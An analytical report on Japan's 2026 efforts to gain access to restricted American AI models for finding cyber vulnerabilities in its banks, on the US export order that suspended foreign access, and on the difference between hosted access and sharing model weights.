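Satsuki Katayama, Japan's minister for finance and financial services, led the effort to get access to the restricted models. She started with the banks because they cannot work without cross-border transactions, including many instant ones with the United States, and because she expected criminals to use such a model mostly to steal money. The government met the financial industry on April 24 to discuss AI threats, and on May 14 it started a working group of banks, IT companies, officials and the Bank of Japan.

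US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Katayama in Tokyo over dinner on May 11 and again the next morning. Her account on May 12, in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), was cautious. She said the Treasury had made considerable progress on protocols with the leading AI companies and that the United States would share what it had learned. She also thought China could catch up within six months to a year, so Western partners had to keep such technology away from unfriendly users.

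She did not mention a promise of access until May 22. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, Bessent had told her directly that the Japanese government and financial sector would get access within about two weeks. He repeated to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that he intended to provide it as quickly as possible. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, met the ruling party's cybersecurity chief in Tokyo on May 15 and said the company hoped to cooperate fully, according to Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*.

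Japan's request therefore went mainly through the two finance ministries. Katayama's account does not mention the NSA or the Pentagon, which had spent years pressing Japan about its defense networks, but both may have had a say in private.

### Project YATA-Shield

While it waited, Japan prepared for many newly discovered flaws. On May 18, the government held its first interagency meeting on AI-related cyber risks and adopted a package of measures called Project YATA-Shield (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*). YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI". The name also refers to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror in Japanese tradition, to express the government's aim of seeing the threat accurately.

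A slide deck by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, divides Project YATA-Shield into two parts. The first part, finding and repairing flaws, includes closer work with foreign governments and large technology companies, warnings to software vendors, and technical help from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The second part helps infrastructure operators and government agencies protect themselves, starting with finance, whose example other sectors are supposed to follow. Adnkronos' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the government also planned to train experts and ask software companies to write patches, small updates that repair flaws.

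Finding a software flaw does not protect anyone until it is fixed. The vendor has to write a patch, and each customer has to test and install it without breaking anything else. Suppose a bank can test and install 20 patches a month and suddenly receives 200. It will need ten months to install them all, and meanwhile attackers can study the patches to find the flaws in the old software.

On May 22 the Financial Services Agency asked financial institutions to prepare for this by treating the risk as a matter for top management and setting up ways to install patches quickly. It also asked them to consider shutting systems down in advance if even thorough measures could not stop an attack, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. Japan could take most of these steps without Mythos, but they depended on someone finding the flaws, and American companies had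 little reason to search a Japanese bank's custom software.

### GPT-5.5, then Mythos

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, was the first to provide access. On May 29 Katayama announced that some Japanese financial institutions had received its GPT-5.5 model to help prevent cyberattacks. The newspaper Nikkei had reported the day before that Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, were likely to get it. Leika Kihara reports for Reuters in *OpenAI gives Japan banks access to latest model, Japan's finance minister says* that the access followed talks between the two governments and that European companies had received similar access earlier.

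The banks probably received a restricted version of GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic described GPT-5.5 as publicly available, so the banks would not have needed government talks to get the ordinary model. In its slides, the health ministry mentions a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave only to certain verified users.

On June 2, Anthropic expanded Mythos access to about 150 additional organizations in more than 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions. The Financial Times listed the countries, citing one person familiar with the matter. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations*, they included Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland, several members of the European Union, and the four Five Eyes members besides the United States (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand).

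Katayama told reporters about it at 10:45 that night. She said she understood that Japan could now use the model, but that actually starting work was "a separate matter". Few Japanese banks wrote their own software, so the IT companies that had built their systems would have to do much of the testing. She would not name the banks or say how many there were, because the contracts were between private companies. The Japanese government paid nothing towards the contracts.

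Katayama said Japan had named other essential sectors in its requests, but officials did not disclose whether any company outside finance had received access, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Digital minister Hisashi Matsumoto, who also oversaw cybersecurity, said "the door has opened" for like-minded nations. He planned to use Mythos within Project YATA-Shield, according to a Japanese report that PulseAugur quotes in *Japan's government gains access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*.

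### What made it difficult for Washington

Bessent's estimate of about two weeks had stretched to three. Katayama did not complain, since "about two weeks" often means three or four in practice, and she called the matter extremely difficult for the American side. In the Financial Services Agency's transcript, she says she imagines that Washington had to settle issues involving classified information and defense, and to consider an "earlier disclosure concerning access for the Five Eyes". She added that Americans "have to shoulder burdens that Japan would not necessarily face."

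Katayama's remark is the closest any official in these accounts comes to linking Japan's access to secrecy, but she was guessing at what American officials had discussed. She did not say that they doubted Japan's security or explain what the disclosure about the Five Eyes was. American officials may simply have found it awkward to promise Japan something that closer intelligence partners were also seeking.

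The classified information may have been American. Anthropic's engineers reportedly helped the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If so, the NSA would have reason to worry about any wide release, because defenders might repair the flaws it was using to spy. That worry would apply even to an ally with perfect security, since an ally that was better at repairing its software might close more of the NSA's secret ways into products both countries use.

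### The export order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two more models. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos for the general public, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in hacking infrastructure. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was for organizations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Japan had joined that group a week earlier, so it could reasonably expect to get Mythos 5.

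Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate Americans from everyone else, so it switched both models off for all users that night.

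The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had apparently learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak was used to find a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

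Some observers saw the order as a punishment. In February, Donald Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The dispute may have made officials quicker to act against Anthropic. But the government also asked OpenAI in June to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, so the dispute cannot be the whole explanation.

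The order was legally unusual because it treated the use of a hosted model as an export. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) makes both points and reports that one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued to overturn the order.

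On June 26 the government relaxed the order to let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to trusted partners and their foreign employees. The partners were more than 100 companies and institutions, all American, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On June 30 the government withdrew the order, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to partners abroad. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

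### What Japan kept

In June, Japan had access to Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. Anthropic said that all its other models would stay available. Formally, Japan lost only Fable 5, which everyone else also lost, and the prospect of getting Mythos 5.

In practice, some foreign members of Project Glasswing lost more. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had an invitation to join but then learned that it would not get access. South Korea's participation also stopped, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. The country's science ministry said it was still establishing the facts. The American companies Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they still had the Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how the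 company was deciding who kept the Preview.

Japan's case is less clear. On June 16 a reporter told Katayama that the government and some banks were able to use the technology, and she did not correct this. She said that Japan was still setting up its testing environment and that a suspension would not necessarily be a major problem at that stage, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. Her answers suggest that Japan had kept its access, or at least had not heard that it was losing it. They also suggest that Japan had barely begun to use the model, so a short interruption would have disrupted little.

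Katayama was more worried that attackers might have learned something from Fable 5 during the three days it had been available worldwide. Four days after the order, Washington had still not given Japan an official explanation. She said that if the United States was going to decide what to disclose and how, Japan would be content with treatment "on a most-favored basis", meaning as good as any other country's.

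She said "Company A" had suspended general access, while "Company B" was still testing with Japan under a limited release. The companies were evidently Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively. As an alternative, she planned to speed up the testing that could continue.

The table shows how the Anthropic models differed.

| Model | Released | Who could use it | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | About 50 organizations, then about 200 | The government and some banks from June 2 |
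| Fable 5 | June 9 | Everyone until June 12 and again from July 1 | Same as everyone else |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | Preview users for three days, then selected American organizations from June 26 | No confirmed access |
| Mythos 5.1 | By September | Selected American organizations at first | No access at release |

By early December it was still not publicly known whether Japan's ministries and banks had received Mythos 5 or 5.1. If they had not, they were searching for flaws with a model from April while some American companies used much newer ones.

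### Britain has to wait too

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. In the weeks before June 9, it helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards. But in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Politico and Bloomberg that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

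A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said the models were tested first in the United States because the developers are "American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Britain's testing of Fable 5 before its release seems to conflict with that account, though American agencies were testing the model in the same weeks and may have started first.

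On October 11, less than three weeks after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. He said it also had Google's most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had not released because of safety concerns, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

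The British dispute was about early access to test models for dangers, whereas Japan had sought a model mainly to defend its banks. Britain had more to offer in return, because the developers and the American government could use its test results. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC that Britain was the best in the world at such testing. Britain's expertise may have helped to reverse the decision, although it had not prevented the delay.

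### Japan looks for other options

The June order showed Japanese companies that they could lose access to a model for political reasons. On June 17 the Daiwa Institute warned that access to a particular model could now disappear overnight. It urged companies to use several suppliers, prepare procedures for switching between them, and include a political cutoff in their emergency plans.

Using several suppliers helps if Washington restricts one company, as it did on June 12, but much less if it restricts them all, and by the end of June it was limiting both Anthropic and OpenAI. A Japanese supplier would avoid this problem. During the ban, the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched a model as an alternative to Mythos and Fable, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026), but it is unclear whether the model could match them at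 finding flaws. Katayama also mentioned a project to develop defensive AI in Japan that involved the investor Masayoshi Son, but Son's partner was OpenAI, so the project would probably leave Japan dependent on an American company.

Chatham House expected allies to compete for access to the strongest American models, and suggested that middle powers also work together. At the G7 summit in France in mid-June, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced AI. Japan would be an obvious candidate, but its access would still depend on Washington's willingness to keep the scheme going. YATA-Shield's plans for cooperation with other governments and technology companies could give Japan more sources of warnings, even if none of those governments has a model like Mythos.

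On July 31 the government also adopted a basic policy to help public bodies and infrastructure operators detect threats early, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Cybersecurity Policy for Early Threat Detection*. In August, Professor Tsuchiya of Keio University, who had served on the government's active cyber defense panel, said that AI had made cyberattacks faster, automated and continuous (News On Japan's *AI Transforms Cyber Conflict as Deterrence Becomes More Difficult*). If defenders need AI to keep up with such attacks, losing a model for three weeks would be much more serious than it was for Japan in June, when the banks were still setting up their tests.

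The surge of attacks in autumn 2026 made this more urgent. The November emergency package, which Ofonagoro (2026) describes in *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*, includes an AI testing team that would find flaws itself, without waiting for an American company or agency to report them. This matters because American policy, as the White House official described it in September, was to secure American systems first, leaving Japanese hospitals and banks with the same software exposed in the meantime.

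A testing team is limited by the models it uses, though, and the most capable ones from friendly countries are American. Japan can therefore rely less on American vulnerability reports only by relying more on American models, at least until it has comparable ones of its own.

### Did security decide who got access?

According to the Financial Times's list, the four Five Eyes members other than the United States joined the Mythos program in the same expansion as Japan. They would have been expected to receive Mythos well before Japan if the United States had ranked its allies by how well they keep secrets. The list also included India and Switzerland, which had not been among the 18 trusted partners in the withdrawn American rule on model weights.

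The June order is even harder to explain on security grounds. It treated a British intelligence officer with the highest clearance the same as a student who had never handled a secret. It also excluded foreign engineers at Anthropic, some of whom had presumably helped build the models. In September, Britain had to wait even though its institute had tested American models for years.

Anthropic said that each organization joining Glasswing would have to meet the company's security requirements. A Japanese megabank could meet them even if Chinese hackers had broken into the Defense Ministry's networks, because the bank has its own networks and staff. Security may therefore help explain why some Japanese banks got access before others, but not why Japan had to wait until June.

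### Did the need for defense?

The need for defense explains more about who got access. Anthropic created Glasswing so that organizations could repair important software, and the program's new members worked in areas such as power, water, health care and communications. Japan got access for its banks partly because Katayama could explain why they were at risk. Japan's weak security, which had worried American officials for years, was in this case a reason to share.

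The United States also gains from safer Japanese banks. American and Japanese banks trade with each other all day, so a successful attack on a Japanese bank could quickly cause losses in New York. In the sharing rule, Japan's poor defenses raised both the chance of a leak and the benefit of sharing. For Mythos, the benefit probably outweighed the risk, since the aim was to repair the weaknesses that made a leak likely.

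Need does not explain the timing, however. Japan's banks needed protection as much on June 13 as on June 11. CISA obviously needed the model from the start but was still waiting for it two months later. Operators of power grids and water systems in Japan presumably needed it too, but the government would not say whether any had received it.

### Or American control?

Most of these events fit the explanation that the US was keeping control of American technology. The first users were mainly American, the June order divided people by nationality, and only American organizations benefited when the government relaxed it on June 26. Mythos 5.1 also went to Americans first, and the September request made this priority explicit. Japan's access on June 2 fits too, because it came after Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks and Japan had negotiated for it with the Treasury.

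Part of the reason is again defense, but only of America's own systems. A government that wants to repair its systems before anyone else learns about the flaws will keep a new model at home for a while. The other motives are harder to separate. Axios described frontier models as new instruments of American influence, and a country that can switch off an ally's access can put pressure on it. There is no public evidence that Bessent asked Japan for anything in return. However, the day after Japan got access, Katayama said the two ministries had been discussing various other financial issues at the same time, according to the Financial Services Agency.

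This explanation also has weak points, since it does not predict that Washington would let Britain's institute test models early again in October or drop the June order after 18 days. The policy changed so often that some changes may have reflected arguments inside the administration more than any settled view of allies. Chatham House called the approach volatile. Still, control is the only one of the three explanations that accounts for the year's largest change, the ban on all foreigners, without ad hoc exceptions.

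Better network security would probably not have given Japan access to Mythos 5 any sooner. Britain, a Five Eyes member with expert testers, could not avoid the delays of 2026, so Japan would have had little chance of avoiding them even with flawless networks.

### Why access to Mythos is not a step towards the weights

Hosted access required very little trust, so June 2 was weak evidence that the United States was coming to trust Japan with advanced AI or might later share the models' weights.

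Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing a model with Japan is worth 10 units to the United States, and that a thief who can use the model does 1 unit of harm a day. If someone steals a Japanese bank's login and the provider notices and blocks it after five days, the harm is 5 units, so sharing access is worthwhile even if a theft is certain. If someone steals the weights, nobody can switch the copy off. The thief might use it for two years, until equally good models are available to everyone, and do 730 units of harm. Sharing the weights is worthwhile only if the chance of a theft is below about 1.4%.

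Officials with opposite views of Japan's security could therefore both approve hosted access and disagree only about sharing the weights. The example leaves out some harm, since a thief with a login might also copy the bank's list of unrepaired flaws, which would stay useful until the bank fixed them. But that loss would fall mostly on the bank and be far smaller than the loss of the model.

A provider can quickly cut off access to a model it hosts, as Anthropic did on June 12 for every user of two models, within hours of receiving a letter. If a Japanese data center had held the weights, the Commerce Department could have ordered it to stop using them, but would have had to rely on Japan to obey. A provider can also monitor how people use a hosted model. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for jailbreaks, which it could not have done with a copy running in someone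 else's data center.

The ban is equally weak evidence that Washington would have refused Japan the weights. In January 2025 the American government exempted Japanese companies from licensing requirements for weights and did not restrict hosted access. In June 2026 it restricted hosted access for every foreigner, though Japan's security had not collapsed in between. Japan needs consent from both the government and the developer. In 2025 a developer could still have refused to send weights that the government allowed, and in 2026 the government blocked access that a developer wanted to sell. In her press conferences, Katayama asked only for access and testing, not weights.

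Hosted access also requires trust from Japan. To find flaws in a bank's software, the model has to read its code, so the bank must send that code to computers that an American company controls. The model then produces a list of ways to break into the bank. Many Japanese institutions keep their systems on their own premises, as Katayama pointed out, and some in Tokyo still remember that the NSA spied on Japanese ministers and companies. With the model's weights, a bank could run the search in its own building, which gives Japan a practical reason to want them.
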